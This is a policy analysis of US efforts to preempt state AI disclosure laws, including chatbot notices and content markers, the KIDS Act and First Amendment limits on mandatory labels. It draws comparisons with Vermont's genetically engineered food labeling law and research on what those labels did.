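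On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considered burdensome. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so this one relies on lawsuits and federal agencies. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court and directed the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones, including laws that might unconstitutionally compel AI companies to disclose information. It also called for the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state rules.

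The order told White House advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws, except those on certain subjects, including child safety. These exceptions limit only the advisers' draft, not the task force's lawsuits. California's notices for minors who use companion chatbots would fit the child-safety exception, but a marker in every AI-generated image probably would not. Maine's notice for shoppers does not fit that exception either, although the White House has said it would not target laws that protect consumers.

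### Bills about advanced AI systems

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill mainly about the safety of powerful AI models and AI's effects on workers. *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (Rep. Lori Trahan's office, 2026) would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The draft defines development as work done before a model's release, such as training and testing. States could still regulate how companies offer and use AI products.

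State requirements for chatbot notices would therefore remain in force, because companies show these notices to people using a finished product. The effect on embedded markers is harder to predict. According to a document from Trahan's office cited in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would preempt the watermarking part of California's AI Transparency Act. It would also preempt another California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

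The draft's wording does not clearly support that reading of the watermarking rule. An image generator adds a marker when someone makes a picture, after the model's release. But a company could argue that the rule regulates development because the company has to build the marking system into the model beforehand. The question became more important in September, when California dropped visible labels and left embedded markers as the main disclosure that AI companies must make.

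The draft mainly targeted state safety laws. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft could preempt three state laws on developers of the most advanced models, and Roll Call identified the states as California, New York and Illinois.

A revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, followed in July. In a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a supporter said it would bring transparency and accountability from "the largest AI developers". Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, praised its "narrower preemption" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. There is little reason for a bill about the largest developers to override state rules that require a notice on a shop's chatbot. The main question for California is whether the narrower clause still covers embedded markers.

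Meanwhile, senators were negotiating their own bill on the most advanced models. The Republican leader, John Thune, led the talks with Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Stan reported that the bill would require companies to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and would let the government block the release of unsafe models. It would also override state AI laws, but the senators had published no text, so it was unclear whether disclosure laws would be among them.

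By late September the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress.

Bills on labeling AI content have attracted less attention. A group of bills introduced around July 4, 2026, included a proposal for metadata labels, a kind of embedded marker. Constantin (2026) judged in *Congress's AI bill pile-up* that almost none of these bills were likely to pass. Another bill, the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, would ban certain deceptive AI media about federal candidates instead of requiring a label. In August, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed it as introduced, with no further progress.

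| Attempt | Would it affect chatbot notices? | Would it affect content labels or markers? | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Possibly, through lawsuits or agency rules | Possibly, by the same means | Cannot override state law by itself |
| Obernolte-Trahan draft, June 2026 | No | California's markers, according to Trahan's office | Sponsors revised it |
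| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Unlikely | Unclear | Not enacted |
| Senate talks, September 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Stalled before the election |
| KIDS Act, June 2026 | Yes, but states could require more | No | Passed the House |

### What the KIDS Act would require of chatbots

The Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, or KIDS Act, combines bills on social media, games, children's privacy and chatbots. The Congressional Record for June 29, 2026, prints the text that the House passed. Its chatbot provisions require two disclosures to minors:

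- **Identity:** The company must tell a minor that the chatbot is an AI system and not a person. It must do so at the start of the minor's first interaction and again whenever the minor asks.
- **Crisis help:** If a minor raises the subject of suicide, the company must explain how to contact a crisis hotline.

The company must also have its chatbot advise minors to take a break after three hours of continuous use, and must not let it falsely claim to be a licensed professional. One supporter, quoted in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Full Committee Markup Recap*, said the identity notice is needed because many children "don't even know they're talking to software".

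These duties apply if the company knows, or should have known, that a user is a minor. The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) says courts would probably ask what a reasonably diligent company would have learned. If a user asks for help with eighth-grade homework every evening, a company would have trouble claiming it didn't know. Some companies might find it easier to show the notice to everyone than to determine which users are minors.

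The bill does not treat a website as a chatbot provider merely because it has a chat function incidental to its main purpose, so a hotel's booking assistant might not need a federal notice, even though a state consumer law like Maine's could require one.

The Federal Trade Commission could seek civil penalties for violations, and state attorneys general could sue in federal court. The federal food standard, by contrast, set no fine for failing to disclose.

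The federal notice would appear much less often than New York's. Suppose a 15-year-old in New York talks to the same AI companion for an hour a day for 100 days and never asks whether it is human.

- The KIDS Act would require one identity notice, on the first day.
- New York's law requires 100, because the company must give one at the start of an interaction, up to once a day.

The KIDS Act's effect in states with strong laws depends on its preemption clause. If that clause, like the food standard's, barred state rules that are "not identical" to the federal one, this teenager could lose 99 of those notices.

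### How the preemption clause changed

The preemption clause became less restrictive as the bill moved through the House. At a December 2025 hearing on an earlier set of child-safety bills, critics objected that the House language was a ceiling on state law (The Washington Times, 2025). In March 2026, the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the KIDS Act 28 to 24, with every Democrat opposed (Axios, *House GOP advances kids' online safety package*, 2026).

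The text that the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) posted for that committee vote barred any state law that "conflicts with" the chatbot provisions. This was already milder than the food standard's clause, because a stricter state law does not always conflict with a weaker federal one.

A company could obey both the KIDS Act and New York's law by giving the federal notice on the first day and New York's notice every day. But courts can also find a conflict when a state law obstructs Congress's aims. A company could argue that Congress chose a single notice so that users would not tire of reading it, and that daily reminders defeat this purpose. The March text had no provision on whether states could impose stricter requirements. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the bill would stop states from passing stronger AI bills, according to The Record's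 *House panel marks up Kids Digital Safety Act*.

On June 22 Pallone announced a compromise with the committee's Republican chairman, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky. Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids' internet safety bill* (2026) reported that preemption had been a sticking point for Democrats, and that a person close to the talks said the new text would set a federal minimum. The compromise text (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) included a new sentence in the chatbot provisions, which let states give minors greater protection. Before the vote a week later, the drafters moved this sentence to a clause covering the whole act.

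| | Food standard, 2016 | KIDS Act in committee, March 2026 | KIDS Act as passed by the House, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State rules it displaces | Disclosure rules "not identical" to the federal one | Rules that conflict with the chatbot provisions | Rules that conflict with the act, but only to the extent of the conflict |
| Stricter state rules | Barred | Not addressed | Allowed if they give minors greater protection |

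During the House debate, Pallone called the bill "a floor, not a ceiling". He said the clause was also meant to let existing lawsuits against chatbot companies continue. The Congressional Research Service describes the bill as a "federal floor" that states could build on.

The exception for stricter laws mentions only minors, but New York's notices also go to adults and Maine's go to consumers of any age. Those rules would probably survive too, because the federal chatbot duties do not cover adults and a company could easily obey both sets of rules.

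The KIDS Act's chatbot duties and preemption clause would also take effect at the same time, one year after enactment. This would avoid the gap that followed the food law, when states lost their power to require labels years before companies had to follow the federal rule.

In 2016 Senator Debbie Stabenow agreed to bar states from setting stricter rules in return for mandatory disclosure. Ten years later Pallone secured a federal minimum that states could exceed, along with new privacy protections for children, and accepted the KIDS Act even though he acknowledged that some parents found it too weak. Companies would therefore gain less than food manufacturers did in 2016. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) warned businesses not to assume that the act would create a single national standard.

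### The Senate's objections

The House passed the KIDS Act by 267 votes to 117 under a fast-track procedure that requires two-thirds of those voting, or 256 votes in this case.

Senators from both parties opposed it, mainly because of its rules for social media. Blackburn and two Democrats, Maria Cantwell of Washington and Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, wanted platforms to have a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent certain harms to children. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reported that the House bill instead calls for "reasonable policies" to address those harms. Cantwell promised not to let "bad legislation with a good title" through, according to Politico's *Kids safety package wins House approval*.

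In August a Senate committee advanced four child-safety proposals on chatbots and addictive design. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* said this set up a clash with the House package, which several senators had called "toothless". The Congressional Research Service expected debate over preemption, so the federal floor in the House package might not survive negotiations between the chambers.

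The White House also wanted broader preemption and was trying to unite Congress behind a bill that would preempt some state AI laws, according to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026). Politico reported that Blackburn, who had led the vote against the 2025 moratorium, was working with the White House on a children's package that could block or replace some of those laws. *Unpacking the scope of the KIDS Act* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) suggested that the bill's House sponsors expected the administration's support, possibly in exchange for backing preemption later. If so, the KIDS Act, which protects state chatbot laws, could help a later bill that weakens them.

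### The Vermont conditions applied to AI

Six conditions helped Congress override Vermont's GE labeling law, but only some of them hold for AI disclosure.

**One national market.** A chatbot company can estimate a user's location from their account or internet connection and show the New York reminder only in New York. The estimate will sometimes be wrong, such as when a user travels or hides their location, but the company can avoid most mistakes by showing the stricter notice more widely.

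Embedded markers are more like food labels because a file can travel anywhere after someone creates it. California's rule applies to systems open to the public in that state, but a company may find it simplest to mark every file. Overriding that rule would not free a global company from adding markers, because the European Union and China also require them.

AI companies face no single deadline that pressures them as much as July 1, 2016, pressured food companies. New York's rule on chatbot notices and California's rule on markers already apply. The next important date is January 1, 2027, when California's duties for large platforms begin. Platforms may want relief before then, but Congress would have only a few weeks to provide it.

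The condition that **more states are about to follow** holds more strongly for AI than it did for food, since several states already have chatbot disclosure laws and many more are considering chatbot bills. Some of these bills also cover age checks or harmful content, which could lead companies to seek a broad federal law that overrides state rules on all of these, including disclosure.

The food industry was more united in 2016 than the technology industry is now. Technology companies have reasons to want uniform rules, but not all of them accept the federal duties that might come with those rules. Groups representing industry, civil society and labor opposed the Obernolte-Trahan draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

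Pallone and other Democrats accepted the KIDS Act after Republicans agreed to let states pass stronger laws. Preemption of stronger state laws has found less support among AI safety groups. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the preemption in the June draft was a "generational mistake." AVERI's praise for the FRONTIER Act suggests that a narrower preemption clause could win over some critics.

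The Senate's 99 to 1 vote in 2025 showed how little support there was for overriding state AI laws without a federal replacement. It does not show how senators would vote on a bill with substantial national rules. In March 2016, Senator Roberts failed to pass a bill for voluntary labels on genetically engineered food, but he helped pass one for mandatory labels less than four months later.

The timing helps the states for now. Bills that Congress has not passed expire when the new Congress begins in January 2027. Control of Congress is also due to change then, after two years of Republican majorities in both chambers. Democrats will therefore have more influence over any preemption clause, and they have favored federal minimum standards that states can exceed more often than Republicans have.

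Only the threat of more state laws is clearly stronger than in 2016. The other conditions are weaker or uncertain, so an override aimed specifically at disclosure is unlikely in the near term. The greater risk is that a congressional deal on AI safety or children's safety will include a preemption clause broad enough to cover disclosure.

### The case for one national rule

A national rule would protect people whose states have done nothing. At the December 2025 hearing, Paul Lekas, of a software industry association, argued that preemption was needed to give all children the same protection. This is a good argument for a federal requirement, but it does not by itself justify barring stricter state laws, because a federal minimum that states could exceed would protect those children too.

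The case for a ceiling depends on the cost of following many different rules. Another speaker told the hearing that letting each state strike its own balance creates a barrier to entry that favors large businesses. For example, if a company spent $2,000 a year per state to track and follow chatbot notice laws, and 30 states had one, it would spend $60,000 a year.

- A start-up with $300,000 in annual revenue would spend 20 percent of it on these notices.
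- A company with $3 billion in revenue would spend 0.002 percent.

These figures are invented. A start-up could cut its costs by giving everyone the strictest notice, but it would still have to find out which notice was strictest and check again whenever a state changed its law.

Uniform disclosures can also be more useful to the public. People would learn to recognize a chatbot notice more quickly if it had the same wording everywhere. Embedded markers could fail to serve their purpose if 50 states required different formats. A federal floor would not prevent this, because states could still add their own formats.

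### The case for state authority

States acted while Congress was still debating. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, told the December hearing that states were "light-years ahead" in regulating AI chatbots. If the 2025 moratorium had passed, it would have stopped New York's companion law and California's markers from taking effect as planned, without replacing them with a federal disclosure rule.

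State laws can also be easier to correct. California dropped its visible-label rule within two months, while the flawed federal exemption for refined foods may last ten years. Technology changes faster than food, so a flawed national AI rule could become outdated or harmful well before Congress or an agency fixed it.

Researchers could also learn what works by comparing what users understand under different state rules. In Utah, a customer generally has to ask whether they are dealing with AI, while in New York, notices appear at set times. A federal ceiling on state rules would end such comparisons, perhaps before anyone knew which approach was better.

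Some opponents of the June draft would accept a national standard if it were strong enough. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, told Roll Call that such a standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The federal food standard protected shoppers in Vermont less than the state law it preempted. The KIDS Act would meet Steinhauser's condition for minors who use chatbots, because it would add a national notice and leave stronger state ones in place.

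The case for a federal ceiling on state rules is weak for chatbot notices, because a company can satisfy most of those rules with one cautious design. It is stronger for the technical format of embedded markers, which have to work across state lines. Congress could set one national format and still let states decide which companies must use it, what platforms must show their users, and how to punish violations.

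## Free-speech limits on mandatory disclosure

Courts can weaken a state disclosure law even if Congress leaves it alone. The First Amendment protects the right to stay silent as well as the right to speak, so a company can argue that a mandatory label forces it to speak. Food companies used this argument to defeat a Vermont labeling requirement for milk, but a judge refused to block the state's later requirement for genetically engineered (GE) food. Creators of AI satire have since used the same argument to defeat a California labeling requirement for election videos. On the courts' reasoning so far, a requirement to tell customers they are dealing with a chatbot looks much more likely to survive a challenge than a requirement to label political videos.

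### Three tests for compelled speech

Judges apply one of three tests to a law that compels speech, and their choice often decides the case. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe the tests, which run from hardest to easiest for a state to pass:

- **Strict scrutiny:** The law must be narrowly tailored to serve a compelling government interest. Few laws survive.
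- **Intermediate scrutiny:** The government's interest must be substantial, and the law must directly advance it without going further than necessary. This test comes from the Supreme Court's *Central Hudson* decision of 1980.
- ***Zauderer* review:** The required statement must be purely factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial government interest, and not unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws survive.

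*Zauderer* (1985) concerned an Ohio rule requiring lawyers who advertised that losing clients would owe no legal fees to add that those clients might still owe other costs. The Supreme Court upheld the rule because it prevented deception and lawyers had only a "minimal" interest in withholding the facts, according to *Opinion and Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion* (2015), the U.S. District Court for the District of Vermont's ruling on the state's GE labeling law.

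A judge can usually choose a test in two steps:

1. Is the speech commercial? Advertisements and product labels usually are. If the speech is not commercial, strict scrutiny normally applies.
2. If it is commercial, is the required statement factual and uncontroversial? If so, *Zauderer* applies. If not, the law must pass at least intermediate scrutiny.

If a state required a shoe shop's chatbot to tell customers that it is automated, *Zauderer* would probably apply, because the shop is selling something and the statement is a plain fact. If the shop also had to say that chatbots give worse advice than people, it could argue that this is a disputed opinion and ask for a stricter test. A comedian who had to put an AI notice on a political sketch could ask for strict scrutiny, even if the notice were true.

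In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court limited the lenient *Zauderer* test. California had required crisis pregnancy centers, which generally oppose abortion, to make certain disclosures. The court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the disclosures concerned abortion, a controversial topic. Companies can now argue that even a factual statement deserves a stricter test if its subject is controversial.

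Courts have not settled how far this argument goes. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, upheld a city's rule requiring shops to warn customers about carrying phones in their pockets. Scientists disagreed about the danger, but the judges did not consider that disagreement a heated political controversy. Courts later rejected cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate and the food chemical acrylamide because the science was disputed. The California Chamber of Commerce brought the acrylamide case on behalf of businesses whose foods contain the chemical (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, *Order*, 2025).

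Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that judges may be more suspicious of a disclosure that implies a product is harmful than of one that explains how it works. This is their reading of recent cases, not a formal rule. If they are right, judges may be less suspicious of a required statement that a chatbot is automated than of a required warning about its dangers.

### Vermont's milk and GE food labels

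In the 1990s Vermont required labels on milk from cows treated with a synthetic growth hormone. The FDA had approved the hormone and found the milk indistinguishable from other milk. Vermont argued that consumers were interested and had a right to know, but did not claim that the label protected anyone's health.

In *International Dairy Foods Association v. Amestoy* (1996), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Vermont, ruled for the dairy companies, holding that consumer curiosity alone could not justify forcing a company to make even an accurate statement. The dairy association later joined the lawsuit against Act 120.

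Vermont's legislators wrote Act 120 with this defeat in mind. They justified the label by citing possible risks to health and the environment, some people's religious objections to genetic engineering, and consumers' interest in making informed choices. Chief Judge Christina Reiss held in 2015 that these reasons went beyond curiosity. She also found that the label was commercial speech and stated a fact, so *Zauderer* applied and the label would probably survive.

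The food companies argued that few consumer issues were more controversial than genetic engineering. Reiss replied that the required statement itself had to be controversial, not just the political debate behind it. Companies that thought the label made their food sound dangerous could add the FDA's view to the package.

Under Reiss's reasoning, claiming that GE food posed a health risk helped Vermont more than saying that shoppers wanted to know, even though there was little evidence of such a risk. She did not decide whether the risk was real, but at that early stage deferred to the legislature's findings and noted that there were studies on both sides. The National Academies' safety findings a year later would have made the health argument harder to defend at trial. Vermont's environmental and religious reasons did not depend on whether the food was safe to eat.

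Reiss was more skeptical of Act 120's ban on calling GE food "natural". The ban restricted speech instead of compelling it, so she applied intermediate scrutiny. Vermont cited a survey in which 61 percent of consumers thought "natural" implied that a food was not genetically engineered. But the law never defined the word, and Reiss pointed out that greenhouses, fertilizers and selective breeding also interfere with nature. Covington's *Court Allows Vermont's GMO Labeling Law to Go into Effect* (2015) explains that she expected the companies to win on this point at trial, but that she did not block the ban because they had not shown it would cause them irreparable harm.

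| | Milk label, 1996 | GE label, 2015 | Ban on "natural", 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the law did** | Required a statement | Required a statement | Prohibited a word |
| **Vermont's reasons** | Consumer interest and the right to know | Health, environment, religion and informed choice | Preventing confusion |
| **Test** | Intermediate scrutiny | *Zauderer* | Intermediate scrutiny |
| **Result** | Vermont lost | Label stood while the case continued | Judge expected Vermont to lose |

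The GE ruling is a limited precedent. Reiss decided only whether to suspend the law before trial, and the trade groups withdrew their appeal after Congress acted. She also ruled three years before *NIFLA*, so a judge today might give more weight to the controversy over genetic engineering.

### California's election deepfake laws

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos, posted a parody campaign advertisement with an altered version of Kamala Harris's voice. In it she seemed to call herself "the ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk shared the video, and his post drew more than 100 million views. Governor Gavin Newsom said that manipulating a voice in this way should be illegal, and on September 17 he signed two laws on election deepfakes. Kohls sued the same day.

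The first law, AB 2839, prohibited knowingly and maliciously distributing certain deceptive election media, such as a fake video likely to harm a candidate's reputation. Anyone who received such media could sue. Satire was exempt only if it was labeled as manipulated. In a video, the label had to stay on screen throughout, in text at least as large as any other text. Kohls said a label that large would cover his entire picture.

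Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked most of AB 2839 two weeks later. In his *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024), he found that the label would drown out a parody's message and would be too burdensome even under the more lenient tests. But he wrote that labeling requirements, if narrow enough, "could pass constitutional muster". He left in force a rule that required audio recordings to include a spoken notice at the beginning, at the end and every two minutes in between.

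California's text-size rule was unusual, so this first ruling did not necessarily threaten other states' labels. The Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024) reported that 20 states had laws requiring labels on AI-manipulated political ads. The legal scholar Jeff Kosseff, quoted by Belanger, thought even the spoken notice risked changing the content of satire.

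Mendez went further in his final ruling in August 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025). He applied strict scrutiny to the label because satire is not commercial speech, and wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke". California suggested dropping the text-size rule to save the label, but Mendez refused because, without the ban on deceptive media, the law would have required labels on satire but not on videos made to deceive voters. He also struck down the rule for audio recordings.

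The decision leaves room for some labels on election deepfakes. Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections, but objected to singling out satire and candidates' own videos instead of labeling deceptive media generally. His order protects only the plaintiffs from enforcement of AB 2839. They are Kohls, the satire site The Babylon Bee and Kelly Chang Rickert. Other creators could use the same arguments if the state tried to enforce the law against them.

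The second law, AB 2655, would have made social media platforms remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). Mendez struck it down too, but for conflicting with Section 230 rather than for violating free speech, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025). Section 230 is a 1996 federal law that protects websites from most liability for what their users post.

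Platforms might make the same argument against California's upcoming requirement that they tell users about AI markers. California could reply that the requirement only adds information and does not force platforms to remove posts.

### Challenges to AI companies' disclosures

The leading case about disclosures by AI developers concerns AB 2013, a California law that requires them to publish summaries of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI sued as the law took effect in January 2026. In March, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law and criticized xAI's reliance on "generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026).

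Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech, reasoning that they help the public decide whether to use xAI's model or another one (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, 2026). He seemed inclined to regard the disclosures as factual and uncontroversial, but he declined to apply *Zauderer* because xAI's case was so far from misleading advertising. He used intermediate scrutiny instead and said it was too early to tell whether the law required more disclosure than necessary. Sokhansanj and Arnold report that he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win.

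The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit. A brief filed in July 2026, *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026), urges the court to apply *Zauderer*. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, also supports the law. Its *Public needs greater transparency into how generative AI systems are built* argues that governments need substantial leeway to require accurate and useful information about products.

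If the Ninth Circuit agrees with Bernal, states will find it harder to defend disclosures meant only to inform a choice. Vermont's GE label might have faced intermediate scrutiny under his approach. California would also need evidence that a disclosure directly advances its purpose, so courts would have to consider whether labels work.

The Justice Department's AI task force, created to challenge state laws, does not appear to have sued over a content label or a chatbot notice. In April 2026, the department did join another xAI lawsuit, which challenges a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* describes this as apparently the department's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since President Trump's December 2025 order. The department relied on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.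 Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that the department's announcement did not mention the task force.

The Colorado case still affected disclosure. According to AI Law Wiki's *DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026), a state bill meant to address the concerns raised in the lawsuit removed disclosure and bias-audit requirements and delayed the law until January 2027. A lawsuit can thus pressure legislators to weaken a law before any judge rules on it.

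### Which AI disclosures are safest

**Chatbot notices in sales** look safest from free-speech challenges. Maine's notice, for example, is short and factual and prevents deception in a sale, so it fits *Zauderer* even for judges who would limit that test to misleading commercial speech.

The best argument against these notices is that some laws apply to more than sales. A chatbot that discusses politics or tells stories may produce noncommercial speech, which frequent interruptions could burden. But New York's reminder every three hours seems light compared with the spoken notice every two minutes that Mendez at first considered reasonable.

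A notice that also gives advice is more open to a free-speech challenge. California's break reminder for minors, for example, makes a recommendation rather than just stating a fact about the product. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit rejected a San Francisco rule that made phone sellers pass on the city's advice about reducing exposure to radiation. California could answer that it has a stronger interest in protecting children, and that advice to take a break is hardly controversial. Warnings about harm face a similar problem. *No 1st Amend exception for CA* (Bilyk, October 2026) describes a free-speech lawsuit against California's mental-health warnings for social media.

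Embedded markers in AI-generated files fall in between. They identify a company's product without covering any of the picture, so California can argue that they barely burden speech. An opponent could reply that the state is attaching a message to satire and art as well as to advertisements. This objection will be stronger once platforms have to show users what the markers contain, although a notice beside a picture interferes with the picture less than text across its middle.

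**Labels on political deepfakes** are the most vulnerable to free-speech challenges, especially when they apply to satire. Mendez favored fact-checking and replies from other speakers, including Community Notes, X's system for letting users add context to posts. The best argument for a label is that viewers see it while they are watching, whereas a correction may arrive after the video has spread. A label also restricts speech less than a ban. A state would have a better chance of defending a law that required a small label on all realistic deepfakes in paid campaign advertisements and exempted obvious jokes.

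### When a person has edited the work

Whether the label "made by AI" is factual depends on what the person did. Suppose an illustrator uses AI to generate a rough picture of a forest and then spends 20 hours repainting it. She did use AI, but "made by AI" leaves out most of her work.

Food companies similarly objected to the words "produced with genetic engineering", arguing that people engineer plants, not foods. Reiss agreed that the phrase was not literally accurate, but held that a reasonable consumer would understand it to mean that the product had a GE ingredient. Vermont also let companies write "partially produced" if less than 75 percent of a food's weight was GE material, but there is no comparable way to measure the illustrator's share of a picture.

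California's current rules avoid some of these disputes by distinguishing AI-created content from AI-altered content and exempting minor edits. But a marker added when the illustrator first generated the forest would not record her later repainting. If the marker survived her edits, a platform could tell viewers that AI had created the picture, even though it was now mostly her own work.

A court might also find the statement controversial. People disagree about whether a work made with AI belongs to the person who used the tool, and the illustrator could argue that "made by AI" forces her to take a side. The state could reply, following Reiss, that a debate about AI art does not make it controversial to say which tool someone used. That reply works better for "made with AI", which is consistent with a person having made the picture too. Letting artists add an explanation, as Vermont let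 food companies do, would help correct a misleading impression. But if a court treats the picture as art rather than commercial speech, even a requirement to label it accurately may have to pass strict scrutiny.

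## What food labels did to opinions, purchases and recipes

Vermont's labels on genetically engineered (GE) food had little lasting effect on what people bought. Opposition to GE food fell in the state after the labels appeared, but the evidence that the labels caused the drop is weaker than the widely reported figure of 19 percent suggests. The response was clearer among manufacturers, some of whom replaced GE ingredients to avoid needing a label.

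### From a label to a different choice

A label can change what a shopper buys only if the shopper notices it, reaches the information, understands it, and cares enough to choose something else. Some people drop out at every step. Suppose 1,000 people pick up a box of cereal whose GE disclosure is behind a QR code:

- 20 percent notice the code, which leaves 200 people.
- 10 percent of those scan it, which leaves 20.
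- 80 percent of those understand what they read, which leaves 16.
- 25 percent of those buy a different cereal, which leaves 4.

Printed words would remove the scanning step. If the other rates stayed the same, 160 people would understand the disclosure and 40 would switch. These figures are invented, and the real gap between codes and printed words might be smaller, because people who scan a code probably care more than the average shopper.

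In a telephone survey of Vermont adults in late 2016 and spring 2017, roughly a third said they had seen a GE label. About half of them said they had used it to act on an existing preference, nearly always to avoid GE food. Another 15 percent said they had no earlier preference but the label had influenced them. The rest said it had not affected what they bought.

Federal law requires the word "bioengineered", which fewer people may understand than "genetically modified". *To buy or not to buy*, from the consumer advocacy group CSPI, reports that 60 percent of survey respondents said they had heard the term "genetically modified" and knew what it meant. Only 40 percent said the same of "bioengineered".

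Labels can also change what producers make. If the cereal company replaces its GE ingredients to avoid the label, all 1,000 buyers get a different product, including the 996 who would have bought the old one anyway. Because the new cereal doesn't need a GE label, a researcher who looked only at sales of labeled food would miss this effect.

### Did the labels reduce opposition to GE food?

Many critics of mandatory labels predicted that the labels would make people more hostile to GE food. Jayson Lusk, an economist at Purdue University, shared that concern. Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018), in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, tested the prediction with 7,871 survey responses from five dates between March 2014 and March 2017. Of these, 2,755 came from Vermont, and the rest came from elsewhere in the country and served as the control group.

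Both groups answered on a scale from 1 to 5, but the questions were different. Vermonters told telephone interviewers whether they supported or opposed the use of GMOs in the food supply, with 5 meaning strong opposition. People elsewhere said in an online survey how concerned they were that genetically modified food posed a health hazard in what they would eat over the next two weeks, with 5 meaning very concerned.

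| Survey date | Vermont: average opposition | Rest of the US: average concern |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 3.741 | 3.188 |
| March 2015 | 3.775 | 3.335 |
| March 2016 | 4.012 | 3.162 |
| *Vermont's law takes effect, July 2016* | | |
| November 2016 | 3.474 | 3.360 |
| March 2017 | 3.715 | 3.188 |

Kolodinsky and Lusk used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in a group affected by a law with the change in an unaffected group. The simplest version takes three steps:

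1. Vermont's average fell from 3.854 before the labels to 3.617 afterward, a drop of 0.237.
2. The average elsewhere rose from 3.229 to 3.273, an increase of 0.044.
3. Vermont's score therefore fell by 0.281 points relative to the rest of the country.

Adjusting for respondents' age, education, politics and other characteristics barely changed this estimate, but adding separate time trends for Vermont and the rest of the country doubled it to 0.594. Leaving out the states near Vermont, where shoppers might have seen the same labels, made little difference to the larger estimate.

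The reported 19 percent is 0.594 divided by 3.077, the model's score for Vermont after labeling, not the share of opponents who changed their minds. A percentage fall usually starts from the higher figure, here the score the model predicted without labels. Purdue University's *Labeling decreases opposition to genetically engineered food* gives that score as 3.671, which would make the fall 16 percent. By the same method, the simple estimate of 0.281 is a fall of about 7 percent. These percentages also depend on how the researchers numbered the answers. If the scale had run from 0 to 4, the same 0.594 points would have been 29 percent of the score after labeling.

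### How strong is the attitude evidence?

The method corrects for some of the effects of using two different questions. If Vermonters always scored higher because of how interviewers asked the question, that gap would exist both before and after the labels, and the method would subtract it. But it cannot correct for events that affect the two answers differently. A news story about herbicides, for example, might increase opposition to GE farming without making anyone more worried about what they will eat in the next two weeks.

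The March 2016 survey affects the results more, because Vermont's opposition was unusually high that month, when the US Senate was voting on whether to override the state's law. Without that survey, the simple estimate falls from 0.281 to about 0.15. Comparing only March 2014 with March 2017 gives an estimate close to zero, since Vermont's average fell by 0.026 and the rest of the country's did not change. The larger estimate of 0.594 also assumes that Vermont's opposition would have kept rising without labels, and counts the prevention of that rise as an effect of the labels.

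Another explanation is that the political fight stirred up opposition, which faded when the fight ended. Kolodinsky and Lusk argue against this because Vermont held no ballot on labeling and so, they say, had no campaigns to sway voters. They also found no significant change in the share of Vermonters who had sought or noticed information about GE food. But *Direct and Indirect Effects of Mandatory GMO Disclosure* (Adalja, Liaukonytė and colleagues, 2021) reports, from interviews with leaders of Vermont Right to Know, a coalition that supported the law, that the coalition ran major campaigns across the state after the law passed.

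Vermont enforced its law for only a month, but the labels stayed on many packages, so people saw them for longer. Several large companies had put the same labels on food across the country, so many people in the control group could have seen them too. The study covers only one state with labels, so some other event in Vermont could have changed opinions in the same months. Interviewing thousands of people makes an unrepresentative sample less likely, but it does not rule out that possibility.

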